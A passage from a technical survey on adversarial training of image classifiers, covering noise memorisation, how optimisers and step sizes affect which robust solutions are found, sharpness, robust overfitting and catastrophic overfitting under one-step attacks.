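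An unlearnable example's score stays near zero even after the network has learned u, so its slope stays near ½ and the network's responses to its noise keep growing. By about T₁, the network has memorised the noise of at least one such example. Robust test error then remains at least ½ in the limit, no better than guessing, even on new examples that carry the learnable signal. The objective is largely responsible here, because a network that does not detect v can lower its loss on unlearnable examples only by fitting their noise.

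A rough calculation shows why memorising one noise patch makes the network easy to attack. A filter that points along a noise patch and responds to it with 1 has weights with an ℓ1 norm of about 0.8/σ. New random noise barely changes the filter's response, but an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε can change it by about 0.8ε/σ, which is more than about 0.8 because the theorem assumes that ε exceeds σ. The attacker could not change the noise patches during training, but at test time it may change every patch, so it can imitate the memorised noise and overpower the signal. Training with attacks on the whole input would discourage this kind of memorisation, but the theorem does not cover that case.

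### A teacher can prevent the memorisation

In adversarial distillation, a network (the student) trains on perturbed inputs to match the output probabilities of an already robust network (the teacher). The slope of the student's loss is the difference between the student's probability for a label and the teacher's. On an unlearnable example, the student's probability starts near ½. If the teacher also gives ½, the difference is zero and the student does not memorise the noise, even well beyond T₁. If the teacher is almost certain, the difference is ½, as in ordinary adversarial training, and Lee and Chung prove that the student memorises noise in the same way. A teacher that causes this memorisation may itself be highly robust, because its confidence comes from a real feature that the student cannot detect.

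Lee and Chung looked for unlearnable examples in real data by training 60 models per architecture on CIFAR10, using six robust training methods with ten random seeds each. With the small MobileNet-V2 architecture, all 60 models misclassified the same 8,979 of the 50,000 training images. With the much larger WRN-34-10, the number was only 1,559. Replacing learnable images with unlearnable ones worsened robust overfitting in adversarially trained networks. Across five distillation methods, robust test accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 7.2 percentage points when the teacher was confident on the unlearnable images, and by 0.5 points when it was uncertain.

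These experiments support the proposed mechanism, but they are far outside the theorem's conditions. The theorem allows at most order log d unlearnable examples and requires the patch dimension d to be at least of order N². For 50,000 images, that would mean patches of billions of numbers, whereas a whole CIFAR10 image has 3,072.

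## Experiments that vary the optimiser, the architecture or the step size

We can learn about selection from comparing two optimisers only if both solve the training problem, meaning that both trained networks classify every attacked training image correctly. Any gap in accuracy on attacked test images then comes from which solution each optimiser found. If either network still misclassifies some attacked training images, a longer run might close the gap.

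However, runs with equal accuracy can differ in how far training has progressed. For instance, suppose a single weight starts at zero and is trained on one example, x = 1 labelled +1, with the exponential loss and a step size of 0.00001. Gradient descent and sign descent both classify the example correctly after one step. After a million steps, gradient descent reaches a weight of 2.4 and a loss of 0.09. Sign descent reaches a weight of 10 and a loss below 0.0001, because its steps do not shrink with the gradient. In a larger model, one run could therefore be much closer to its limiting direction than the other. Stopping both at the same loss removes part of this difference.

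### Four points in the plane, and 2s against 9s

Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on four points: (−0.5, 1) and (2, 1) with label +1, and (−0.5, −1) and (−0.75, −1) with label −1. The direction (0, 1) has the largest ℓ2 margin, which is 1. They ran standard training and adversarial training for 25,000 steps each, using ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.95 for the latter. Both methods converge to the direction (0, 1), because an ℓ2 attack lowers every direction's ℓ2 margin by the same amount, but adversarial training approached it much faster. The robust loss in adversarial training fell about as fast as the loss in standard training, while its loss on the clean points fell far faster.

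The size of the weights explains both effects. If w points along (0, 1) and has length r, every clean point has a score of r, and an attack of radius 0.95 reduces that score to 0.05r. The robust exponential loss therefore doesn't fall to 0.01 until r reaches about 92, when the clean loss is about 10⁻⁴⁰. Standard training reaches a loss of 0.01 at r = 4.6. The part of w perpendicular to (0, 1) stays bounded, so the angle between w and its limiting direction also shrinks as r grows.

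A second simulation used ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.5, for which the best direction is again (0, 1). Li and colleagues compared it with attacks bounded in the ℓ1000 norm, which closely approximates ℓ∞, and the two runs behaved almost identically over 500,000 steps. Standard training and training with any of these attacks converge to the same direction on the four points, so the simulations test how fast training converges but cannot show that an attack changes which solution it selects.

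Li and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer to tell 2s from 9s in MNIST, using stochastic gradient descent with batches of 128 images. The attack was PGD with 20 steps, at radius 2.8 in ℓ2 or 0.1 in ℓ∞. Adversarial training again lowered the clean training loss faster than standard training did. The advantage was largest for the narrowest network and shrank as width increased. Li and colleagues suggest that wider networks have larger margins, so a fixed radius is a smaller fraction of the margin.

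The reported curves cover only clean training images, so they do not show how robust the networks became. The comparison is also between two objectives rather than two optimisers, so it is not evidence of implicit bias.

### Gradient descent and coordinate descent on synthetic data

Tsilivis and colleagues tested selection more directly, using linear classification in 512 dimensions. They labelled each input by the sign of its inner product with a random weight vector, called the teacher. Both the teacher and the inputs can be dense, with nearly all entries non-zero, or sparse, with about four non-zero entries. The researchers trained on the labelled data under ℓ∞ attacks with three methods: gradient descent on a linear model, coordinate descent on the same model, and gradient descent on the diagonal network. The diagonal network's margin problem favours a small ℓ1 norm.

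For every training set, they first ran coordinate descent without an attacker for 100,000 steps. The margin of the resulting classifier estimates the largest radius at which the data stay robustly separable. They then trained at fractions of that radius, such as a quarter, so that a robust solution was certain to exist. Each run stopped when the training loss reached 0.001, or after 200,000 steps. They measured the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on 262,144 new points. When robust training accuracy is 100%, the gap equals the robust test error.

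With a dense teacher and dense inputs, gradient descent, coordinate descent and the diagonal network had similar gaps in standard training. In adversarial training with few examples, gradient descent's gap was more than 20 percentage points larger than the other two gaps. With a sparse teacher and dense inputs, coordinate descent and the diagonal network were already ahead in standard training, and their lead grew when Tsilivis and colleagues trained and tested at a quarter of the largest radius.

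An ℓ∞ attack of radius ε lowers a linear score by ε‖w‖₁. If the inputs have independent entries of variance 1, the score has standard deviation ‖w‖₂, so the attack lowers it by ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ standard deviations. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is about 18 for 512 Gaussian weights and 2 for four equal weights. An attack of radius 0.05 therefore lowers the dense classifier's score by 0.9 standard deviations and the sparse one's by 0.1. Even when the teacher is dense, a classifier of smallest ℓ1 norm that fits 64 examples needs at most 64 non-zero weights, which limits the ratio to 8.

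An ℓ∞ attack lowers the ℓ1 margin of every direction by the same amount, so it leaves the limit of coordinate descent unchanged at every radius that the data allow, just as ℓ2 attacks leave that of gradient descent unchanged. The 20-point difference therefore does not mean that the attack changed what coordinate descent selects. The ℓ∞ attack does move the limit of gradient descent towards solutions with a smaller ℓ1 norm. The gap between the methods still grew, at least partly because Tsilivis and colleagues tested standard training on clean points and adversarial training on attacked ones, where a large ℓ1 norm does more damage.

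With a dense teacher and sparse inputs, coordinate descent had no advantage over gradient descent at some positive radii. This agrees with the upper bounds on robust test error for the two norms. However, the same bounds predicted roughly equal performance for a dense teacher and dense inputs at larger radii, where the experiment showed its largest effect. The prediction may have failed because the bounds hold only up to constants.

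Coordinate descent's lead, averaged over training sets of 64 to 1,024 examples, grew as the radius rose from zero to a quarter of its maximum. The lead must vanish at the maximum radius, where all the methods have the same solution. Greater robustness could also come with lower clean accuracy. With a dense teacher and dense inputs, at half the maximum radius, gradient descent produced a less robust classifier than coordinate descent, but one that generalised better on clean points.

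These simulations come close to isolating the algorithm's effect, since the attack is exact and the linear runs start from the same weights and stop at the same loss. But with sparse inputs and 1,024 examples, the data had a small margin and training was so slow that robust training accuracy stayed just below 100%. The diagonal network started from weights of about 0.00003, which Tsilivis and colleagues chose to bring out its bias sooner, so its results may not hold for larger starting weights. Dense Gaussian inputs can fall arbitrarily close to the teacher's boundary, where the attack would make even the teacher misclassify some test points, so part of every gap in those experiments is unavoidable.

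### Networks trained on handwritten digits

For networks, Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent with sign descent rather than coordinate descent, which is too slow for large models and which they found hard to run at large radii. Their first network had one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases, which makes it homogeneous. They trained it to separate 2s from 7s on small random subsets of MNIST. Both optimisers used all the training images at every step, a step size of 0.00001, the exponential loss, and starting weights scaled down by a factor of 100. The attack was PGD with ten steps of size ε/5.

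In standard training, the choice of optimiser hardly affected test accuracy. In adversarial training at ε = 0.2, gradient descent and sign descent both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but sign descent's accuracy on attacked test images was 4.11 percentage points higher, averaged over three random seeds. Gradient descent lost robust test accuracy late in training, but sign descent did not. In runs on 100 images at ε = 0.2 and 0.3, the optimisers again differed more than in standard training.

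Linear theory would have suggested the opposite order. For a linear classifier, sign descent favours weights of equal size, and on the two-point example its solution was less robust to ℓ∞ attacks than gradient descent's. In a network, however, sign descent limits the largest parameter in any layer, which is not the same as controlling how the output responds to the input. Tsilivis and colleagues predicted only that the two optimisers would find different solutions, not which would be more robust.

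The result is good evidence that the optimiser matters beyond its ability to fit the training set, but weaker evidence about which solutions training approaches in the limit. Both optimisers used the same step size, and as in the single-weight example, sign descent's steps do not shrink with the gradient, so the 4.11-point difference could partly reflect one run being further along. The experiment also used PGD to measure training accuracy, so one of the networks might still fail on training perturbations that PGD did not find. Three seeds, each with its own images and starting weights, give little idea of how much the difference varies.

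In convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, the order reversed, and gradient descent was more accurate under attack than sign descent. The differences were largest when training images were few and the radius was large. Tsilivis and colleagues compare this with linear models, where rewriting the same classifier as a diagonal network changes which solution gradient descent selects.

However, other things changed along with the architecture. The convolutional networks had bias terms, so they were not homogeneous. They used the cross-entropy loss, a standard initialisation and ten classes instead of two. Gradient descent used a step size of 0.1, while sign descent used 0.0001 because it diverged at the larger values tried. Any of these differences might have contributed to the reversal.

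In the convolutional comparison, Tsilivis and colleagues did match the runs by training loss. They recorded accuracy at the first epoch in which the loss fell below 0.001, or below 0.1 in the hardest settings, where lower values were difficult to reach. An average loss of 0.1 over 1,000 images gives a total of 100, but the margin argument for homogeneous networks under the exponential loss applies only once the total is below 1. The experiment therefore compares solutions from well before the stage that the theorems describe. One apparent difference, at 10,000 images and ε = 0, was an artefact of sign descent becoming unstable near the end of training.

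### What sign-based optimisers learn without an attacker

Many practitioners train with Adam, which averages recent gradients and divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Without the averaging, Adam becomes sign descent. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares Adam and sign descent with gradient descent in standard training, on a problem simple enough to show why the methods differ.

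The inputs have two informative coordinates. The positive class forms two clusters, at the upper right and lower right of the plane, and the negative class forms one cluster on the left. The first coordinate alone separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends and uses both. Vasudeva and colleagues analyse a two-layer ReLU network with unlimited data, a fixed output layer and a simplified linear loss. They prove that gradient flow turns every hidden unit towards the first coordinate, which gives a straight boundary. Under sign descent from small starting weights, units with a positive output weight turn towards (1, 1) or (1, −1) and units with a negative output weight turn towards (−1, 0), which gives a bent boundary.

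This happens because the gradient in the second coordinate is small, so gradient descent takes small steps there, whereas sign descent takes equal steps in both coordinates. In simulations with 100 hidden units, Adam found the same three directions as sign descent. It also did better than stochastic gradient descent on several image and text benchmarks in which an easy but misleading feature usually agrees with the label.

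These experiments involve no adversarial perturbations, so the benefit may not carry over to adversarial training. A small attack can reverse a coordinate with a weak signal, so an optimiser that readily learns such coordinates could produce a more fragile classifier. However, adversarial training also changes the gradients and lowers the weight on a feature once the attack reverses it. These two effects oppose each other, and experiments with standard training cannot show which is stronger. Feng and Paudice also cite a result on Muon, an optimiser that evens out the strength of an update across a weight matrix's directions, but that result concerns standard training too.

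### Step size in linear classifiers

By Feng and Paudice's theorem for linear logistic regression, changing only the constant step size should change the path of the weights but not their limiting direction. Convergence to that direction can be slow. On the points (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5) with ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.25, the two weights grow like 4 ln t and 4 ln ln t after t steps, so the ratio of the second to the first tends to 0%. With a step size of 1, this ratio is still roughly 20% after a million steps. Under standard training, it tends to 50%.

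With large steps, the loss in standard logistic regression on separable data may rise and fall at first, but eventually it only falls. Feng and Paudice show that this can fail in adversarial training by constructing a single training example for which the robust loss keeps rising from time to time, however long training continues. The example has one strong feature and a huge number of features weaker than ε. The weights on the weak features jump back and forth across zero, which can raise the loss by more than progress on the strong feature lowers it. For any number of steps fixed in advance, Feng and Paudice can choose the example so that the robust loss is still above a positive constant at the end, whatever the step size.

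### Sharpness in four network architectures

In deep networks, the step size also limits which regions of the loss surface training can settle in. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the curvature in the most curved direction. For a loss of ½λw² with positive curvature λ, a gradient step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ, so w shrinks if λ is below 2/η and grows if λ is above it. With η = 0.005, the threshold is 400, and each step multiplies w by −0.5 at a curvature of 300 and by −1.5 at a curvature of 500. Cohen and colleagues observed in 2021 that, in standard training with full-batch gradient descent, sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and then hover there, a pattern known as the edge of stability.

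Feng and Paudice repeated this kind of experiment with adversarial training. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes, using the squared loss and full-batch gradient descent. The networks had between 293,000 and 854,000 parameters. They generated the attacks with FGSM, at ℓ∞ radii of 2/255 to 4/255 and ℓ2 radii of 28/255 to 112/255.

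Sharpness rose at first, as in standard training, then began to oscillate and drift downwards, away from 2/η. The robust loss started to oscillate at about the same time, while still falling over longer periods. Feng and Paudice found the same pattern with PGD, with 600 and 800 training images, and on SVHN, a data set of photographed house numbers. In standard training, sharpness hovered near 2/η in every CIFAR10 setting except the fully connected network at the smallest step size.

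Adversarial training changes the data at every step, which might by itself alter how sharpness evolves. To test this, Feng and Paudice tracked sharpness in a convolutional network while adding small random perturbations to the training images at each step. The sharpness curve looked like that of standard training, so changing the data is not enough to produce the downward drift in sharpness seen in adversarial training.

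However, the control does not separate the direction of an attack from the size of its effect. For a linear score with Gaussian weights on a CIFAR10 image, which has 3,072 values, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε changes the score by about 44 times as much as a typical perturbation that randomly raises or lowers each value by ε. Random perturbations may leave sharpness unchanged because they hardly change the loss.

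Feng and Paudice's sharpness measurements may also understate the curvature of the robust loss. They computed the Hessian with the adversarial examples held fixed, as other studies do, because differentiating through the attack would take too much computation. With an exact attack, the robust loss equals the fixed-example loss at the current weights and is at least as high everywhere else, so it must curve upwards at least as strongly in every direction. The measured sharpness can therefore fall below 2/η while the robust loss remains too curved, or too kinked, for the step size. This could explain why the loss kept oscillating as the measured sharpness fell, but the experiments do not test this explanation.

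The perturbation radii were also small, at most half the usual 8/255 in the ℓ∞ case. Because the runs compare two objectives, all the solutions that the robust loss favours could have lower sharpness, whether or not gradient descent selects flat ones among equally good solutions.

### A model with two parameters

A small model removes that ambiguity, because one can write down all its minimisers. Feng and Paudice take the predictor y(x + z), where z is the input and x and y are the parameters, and train it on a single example with input 0 and target 0. The loss is the Huber loss h(s), which equals s²/2 for |s| ≤ 1 and |s| − ½ beyond that. The attacker can move the input by up to ε, so the robust loss is

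$$\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon} h\big((x+\delta)\,y\big)=h\big((|x|+\varepsilon)\,y\big).$$

Without an attacker, the loss is zero whenever x or y is zero. With an attacker, it is zero only when y is zero, whatever the value of x. Each minimiser (x, 0) has sharpness (|x| + ε)², so the robust loss has minimisers of every sharpness from ε² upwards.

Feng and Paudice start both parameters at a size of order 1/√η, with y larger than x and y² − x² slightly above 2/η. Earlier work shows that gradient descent without an attacker then ends at a point (0, y) with sharpness just below 2/η. Feng and Paudice prove that with an attacker and a fixed ε > 0, the limiting sharpness is at most of order η + ε² when the step size η is small enough, provided gradient descent never lands exactly on a point where the loss is not smooth.

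The updates show how this happens. While y is positive and (|x| + ε)y is above 1, one step of gradient descent gives

$$x\to x-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(x)\,y,\qquad y\to y-\eta\,(|x|+\varepsilon).$$

With η = 0.01, 2/η is 200. Both kinds of training start at x = 11.9 and y = 19.8. In both, x crosses zero after about 70 steps, when y is still about 15.8, and then jumps back and forth across zero. Without an attacker, y falls only as long as x keeps jumping. Once y² is below 200, the jumps shrink to zero, and training ends near y = 14.1, with a sharpness of about 199. With ε = 0.1, the update for y contains an extra 0.1 that does not depend on x, so y continues to fall even when x is almost zero. Closer to the minimum, each step multiplies y by 1 − η(|x| + ε)², which is always below 1, so y tends to zero and the run ends near (0, 0), with a sharpness of about 0.01.

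Gradient descent thus selects one of the flattest minimisers from a set that includes arbitrarily sharp ones. But the selection depends on the starting point, and the theorem covers only starts with y larger than x. Under gradient flow, the difference between (|x| + ε)² and y² stays constant as long as x is not zero. From x = 5 and y = 3 with ε = 0.1, that difference is 17, so y reaches zero when x is about 4, and the final sharpness is 17. Standard training from the same point ends with a sharpness of 16, so adversarial training does not lead to a flatter solution from this start.

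## Overfitting observed in adversarially trained image networks

Ordinary adversarial training runs on image data also show large changes in robustness that the training loss does not reflect. These runs use larger networks and data sets than the controlled comparisons above, but they are weaker evidence about implicit bias because they were not designed to separate the effects of the optimiser from those of the objective.

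### Robust overfitting

In robust overfitting, robust test error rises late in adversarial training while robust training error keeps falling. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found it on every data set they tried. On CIFAR10, they trained a wide residual network against PGD attacks of ℓ∞ radius 8/255 for 200 epochs (passes over the data), cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then climbed to 51.4%.

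The table gives their lowest robust test error at any epoch and their average error over the last five epochs, in per cent. CIFAR100 is a version of CIFAR10 with 100 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs.

| Data set | ℓ∞ best | ℓ∞ final | ℓ2 best | ℓ2 final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0 | 45.6 | 25.2 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR100 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 56.8 | 62.5 |
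| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 | 63.0 | 94.8 |

The size of the increases on ImageNet is less certain because those figures come from further training of networks that others had released, and the error curves were noisy.

Overfitting doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy on clean images. In the CIFAR10 run, clean test error fell slightly, from 13.9% at the best epoch to 13.4% at the end. Lee and Chung found that, without an attack, the network still correctly classifies the test images that lose their robustness between the best and last epochs. The decision boundary has moved closer to these images without crossing them.

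The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best epoch. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images to choose that epoch for a smaller network and got a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when they chose it using the test images. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched TRADES, a more elaborate method that penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images. Penalties on the weights and two kinds of data augmentation did no better than early stopping. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the rise in error more gradual but did not prevent it. Wider networks were more robust but still overfitted.

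Early stopping is now routine. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) benchmarks 21 training methods and selects the final weights for each by robustness on held-out images. Robust overfitting nevertheless remains a problem. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows it on CIFAR10, where it is severe at large perturbation radii and milder at 2/255, and *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) still discusses it as part of a persistent challenge. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Tian, 2025) surveys the proposed causes, calls the current understanding "far from being conclusive", and notes that the remedies lower robust test error by only a few per cent.

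### Memorised labels

An attacked image keeps the label of the original, even if the perturbation has made its content more ambiguous. If an attacked picture of a cat should count as a cat with probability 0.9 and as a dog with probability 0.1, training still pushes the network towards complete certainty that it is a cat. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) treat this mismatch as label noise and prove, under smoothness assumptions, a lower bound on its amount that grows with ε while ε is small.

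To test the idea, they perturbed 5,000 CIFAR10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then ran standard training on these fixed images. Test error still rose late in training when the perturbation radius was large. It did not rise when they added Gaussian noise instead, even at a radius of 80/255. This kind of overfitting therefore does not require an attack that changes with the weights.

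Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, also attribute the overfitting to labels, but focus on hard examples near the decision boundary. They trained two networks independently and ranked the training images by robust loss in each. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.85, where 1 means identical order, so an image's difficulty depends mostly on the data rather than the training run. They then added a penalty that keeps predictions on attacked images close to a running average of earlier predictions. With the penalty, robust test accuracy fell by 0.96 percentage points between the best and final epochs, compared with 7.72 points without it.

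This is good evidence that overconfident fitting does harm, though the penalty might help whatever the cause of the harm. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) independently supports the mechanism. It finds that, in a simple problem based on MNIST, fitting deliberately wrong labels raises the error under attack much faster than the error on clean images.

### Attacks that change in difficulty

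In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) tested which training examples contribute to robust overfitting by leaving some out. Removing examples with a small robust loss eliminated the overfitting, but removing those with a large robust loss did not. Most of the overfitting came from examples whose loss became small only after the first learning-rate cut. They suggest that the network grows more robust while ε stays fixed, so the attack becomes too weak to make these examples useful.

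Tian points out that this account seems to conflict with that of Dong, Xu and colleagues, who blame overfitting on examples with a large loss. Timing may explain part of the conflict, because a hard example has a large loss before the network memorises it and a small one afterwards. But Yu and colleagues removed the large-loss examples before overfitting began, which should have removed many of the hard ones, and overfitting still occurred. If label noise is spread across nearly all images, as Dong, Liu and Shang propose, enough of it could remain after that removal to cause overfitting.

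Removing small-loss examples also means that training stops pushing an example's loss lower once it falls below the threshold. This amounts to early stopping for each example separately, which could prevent overfitting whatever its cause, so the result is hard to interpret.

Tian measured difficulty differently, by perturbing the data against networks from successive stages of adversarial training, then running standard training on each perturbed data set. Perturbations from later stages produced data that were harder to generalise from, and this difficulty rose with the gap between robust training and test error in the original run. Examples can thus become easier to fit, as Yu and colleagues observe, while becoming less informative about new images. This correlation does not establish which change causes the other. In a theoretical analysis, Tian attributes the difficulty to the sign function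 in PGD, which can reverse a whole step in a pixel when the gradient there changes only slightly.

### Too few training images

In simple data models, robust classification provably requires many more examples than standard classification. Rice and colleagues tested the effect of more data by adding 500,000 images labelled by a standard classifier. The best robust test error fell from 46.7% to 40.2%, and the severe rise in error late in training disappeared. However, the error fluctuated so much from epoch to epoch that its final average was 47.1%.

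The number of images cannot be the only factor, since ImageNet has over a million and showed the largest increases, though it also has far more classes. The effect of extra data does not rule out memorisation. In Lee and Chung's two-layer model, for example, the time needed to memorise noise grows in proportion to the number of training examples, so more data would reduce robust overfitting within a fixed training time by delaying memorisation.

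### A late-acting implicit bias

Implicit bias could also explain the late rise. After fitting most of the training images, gradient descent might keep moving towards a limiting solution that is less robust on new images than the networks from earlier in training. The closest thing to direct evidence is the MNIST experiment in which gradient descent lost robust test accuracy late in training but sign descent did not.

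The image results above do not test this explanation, because robust training loss falls substantially between the best and final networks. Any optimiser that fitted the data as closely might perform just as badly. Rice and colleagues also used weight decay in most of their runs, so even if training favoured some networks over others that fitted equally well, weight decay could be the cause.

Their run with extra images is closer to a comparison of networks with equal training error. After robust training error had levelled off, robust test error still varied with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points over the last five epochs. Networks that fit the attacked training images about equally well can therefore differ considerably in their error on attacked test images. However, the same optimiser produced all of these networks, and the fluctuations are not evidence that it is biased towards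 any of them.

Averaging the weights over a training run can also make a large difference to robust accuracy. In the CIFAR10 benchmarks that Pan reports, PGD training reaches 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and 50.5% with averaged weights. Averaging changes the returned solution without adding a term to the objective. But without the two networks' training losses, we cannot tell whether averaging selects among solutions that fit the training data equally well or prevents the network from fitting the data as closely.

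Dong, Xu and colleagues tested two measures of the norm of the weights relative to the margin, and neither reliably predicted how well robustness carries over to test images. Some networks trained on random labels had lower values than networks trained on the correct ones. The flatness of the robust loss around the weights was a better predictor. The margin theorems suggest that the bias works through the size of the weights, in which case one would expect the norm-based measures to predict robust generalisation. The results count against a simple rule that smaller norms mean better robust generalisation, but the comparison mixes networks trained with different labels and penalties, so it does not show what an optimiser selects for a given data set.

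Networks may also still be far from the limit of training after 200 epochs. When Dong, Liu and Shang trained a large network for much longer at a fixed learning rate, its robust test error began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. The error of a medium-sized network rose and did not come back down, while that of a small network only fell. A late-acting bias that always made networks less robust could not by itself explain why the large network's error fell again.

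### Collapse under one-step attacks

Adversarial training with a fast one-step attack such as FGSM can fail abruptly. *SORA* (2026) describes how robustness to multi-step attacks can fall to 0% within a few epochs while robustness to FGSM rises rapidly. Wong and colleagues identified this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, in 2020 and showed that starting the attack from a random point can prevent it.

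The remedy's success depends on the training schedule and the attack's step size. Rice and colleagues used random starts with a step of 10/255 and still saw a collapse when they trained to convergence. Reducing the step to 7/255 prevented it, but robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8% because of ordinary robust overfitting. They note that a collapse can be detected by running a stronger attack on the training images, whereas robust overfitting shows up only on images outside the training set.

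Pan tracked the collapse in a residual network trained on CIFAR10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. It occurred between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. Within 100 batches, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations was 0.82 before the collapse and 0 afterwards, meaning their directions had become unrelated. Even a three-step PGD attack did not reveal the collapse, since accuracy under that attack was 86%.

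FGSM can miss the worst perturbation, so a robust network and a fragile one can have the same training loss. Suppose the attacker can shift one coordinate of a positive example by δ, between −1 and 1. One network gives the perturbed example a score of 4 + δ, and another gives it 1 + 0.5δ − 2.5δ³. Both scores increase with δ near zero, so FGSM chooses δ = −1 for both networks, which gives them the same score of 3 and the same training loss. This is the first network's lowest score, but the second network's score falls to −1 at δ = 1, where it misclassifies the example.

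Pan found the same ambiguity in the trained networks. Let w be the weights at some point in training and w̄ the running average of the weights up to then. Pan measured the training loss and the robustness along the line

$$w(\alpha)=\bar w+\alpha\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1,$$

and recomputed the FGSM attack at every point. After the collapse, w̄ was still robust and w was not. The loss on FGSM examples stayed within 7.5% of its usual level all the way from w̄ to w, but accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% of its starting value. A low loss on one-step attacks therefore does not determine whether the network is robust.

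Pan proposes that the weights drift at random in directions where the training loss is nearly flat, so nothing pulls them back. But the drift is unlikely to be pure chance, because all three runs collapsed at almost the same time, and Pan acknowledges that plain FGSM training drifts in a persistent direction. Training can also push the weights in directions where the measured loss is flat, because with an inexact attack a training step need not follow the gradient of that loss. Explanations in other papers focus on how the network responds to the perturbations. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) proposes that the network overfits to the perturbations as if they were the trigger of a backdoor attack, a planted pattern that controls the network's output.

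In other one-step methods, whether training collapses can depend on the random seed. A control experiment in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) collapsed on one of three seeds, and a method that Pan developed collapsed on two of four. Pan prevented these collapses by resetting the weights to their running average when robustness on held-out images dropped sharply. In two runs that were identical up to epoch 18, resetting at the first sign of collapse led to 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 7.9% when the reset came one epoch later.

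Both runs used the same training objective, so their different results came from a small change to the algorithm. This does not show an implicit bias among minimisers of the robust loss. A collapsed network fails against stronger attacks on its own training images, so its robust loss is much higher than a robust network's, and an exact inner maximisation would reveal the difference.

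## How the missing results could be obtained

Existing theorems do not cover approximate attacks, most networks with biases or skip connections, or runs that stop at ordinary loss values. Five theoretical approaches could fill parts of these gaps, and experiments on small models could test their predictions. Proposals from published work are cited below. The other arguments and the experimental protocol are new suggestions, and the proofs of those arguments are only sketched.

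### Treating an approximate attack as a gradient error

A training step with an approximate attack differs from a gradient step on the robust loss, and an open question is how large the difference can be before the margin results fail. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* answers a similar question for standard training with the ℓ2 norm. If the cosine between the weights' movement and the negative gradient tends to 1, and the weights converge in direction with a positive margin, the limit is still a KKT point. The paper uses this to cover momentum methods, whose steps follow an average of past gradients, when the learning rate decays fast enough.

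The lowest score that an attack can give an example is itself homogeneous in the weights, so the argument should carry over if one measures the cosine against the gradient of the robust loss. The remaining step is to show which attacks meet the condition. An attack with a constant percentage error may not meet it. Suppose two training examples both have a worst-case score of 100, and the score the attack finds for one of them is off by 1%. The exponential loss then weights the two examples in the ratio 2.7 to 1 instead of equally. If the weights grow until both worst-case scores are 1,000, the same 1% error makes the ratio about 22,000 to 1. There is no reason to expect PGD with a fixed number of steps to become more accurate as the weights grow.

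For linear classifiers, a weaker guarantee survives a constant error. Let u be the unit vector with the largest robust margin, γ. Even a poor attack returns an allowed perturbation, so u gives every perturbed example a score of at least γ. Write ŝᵢ for the scores of the n perturbed examples under the current weights, and L̂ for their summed exponential loss. If the weights follow the gradient computed at these examples, then

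$$\frac{d}{dt}(u\cdot w)\ \ge\ \gamma\hat L,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\|w\|_2\ \le\ \hat L\;\frac{\min_i \hat s_i+\log n}{\|w\|_2}.$$

Since ‖w‖₂ ≥ u·w, the long-run average of the margin on the perturbed examples, weighted by L̂, is at least γ. If the attack always comes within κ‖w‖₂ of the worst score, the same average of the true robust margin is at least γ − κ. This bounds how much robust margin is lost to a weak attack, but it does not determine the direction of w.

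The argument fails for deep networks, where no fixed direction u raises every score at all weights. For these networks, one can at least measure the cosine by comparing the gradients from the training attack and a much stronger attack. If the cosine stays well below 1 late in training, this condition cannot explain the run.

### Keeping the attack's steps in a continuous-time model

Gu and Guo (2021), in *An SDE Framework for Adversarial Training, with Convergence and Robustness Analysis*, approximate adversarial training by a stochastic differential equation, which describes a continuous path with random noise. Their attack takes K steps along the raw input gradient. Each step has the same size η as a training step, and a penalty on the perturbation replaces the hard limit. To first order, the attack moves the input by Kη times the gradient. With batches of one example, training on average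 approximately descends

$$g(w)+\frac{K\eta}{2}\,\mathbb E\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2^2+\frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla g(w)\|_2^2 ,$$

where g is the expected loss on clean data. The middle term penalises the loss's sensitivity to the input. The last term also appears for standard stochastic gradient descent.

Gu and Guo prove that, over a fixed training time, the equation predicts average quantities with an error of order η². In a simulation with a ten-dimensional quadratic loss, the error shrank like η^2.08. They also trained logistic regression on five features from 50 random starts. The sensitivity term kept falling in adversarial training, whereas in standard training it fell and then rose. Clean test accuracy was 0.78 with adversarial training and 0.84 with standard training.

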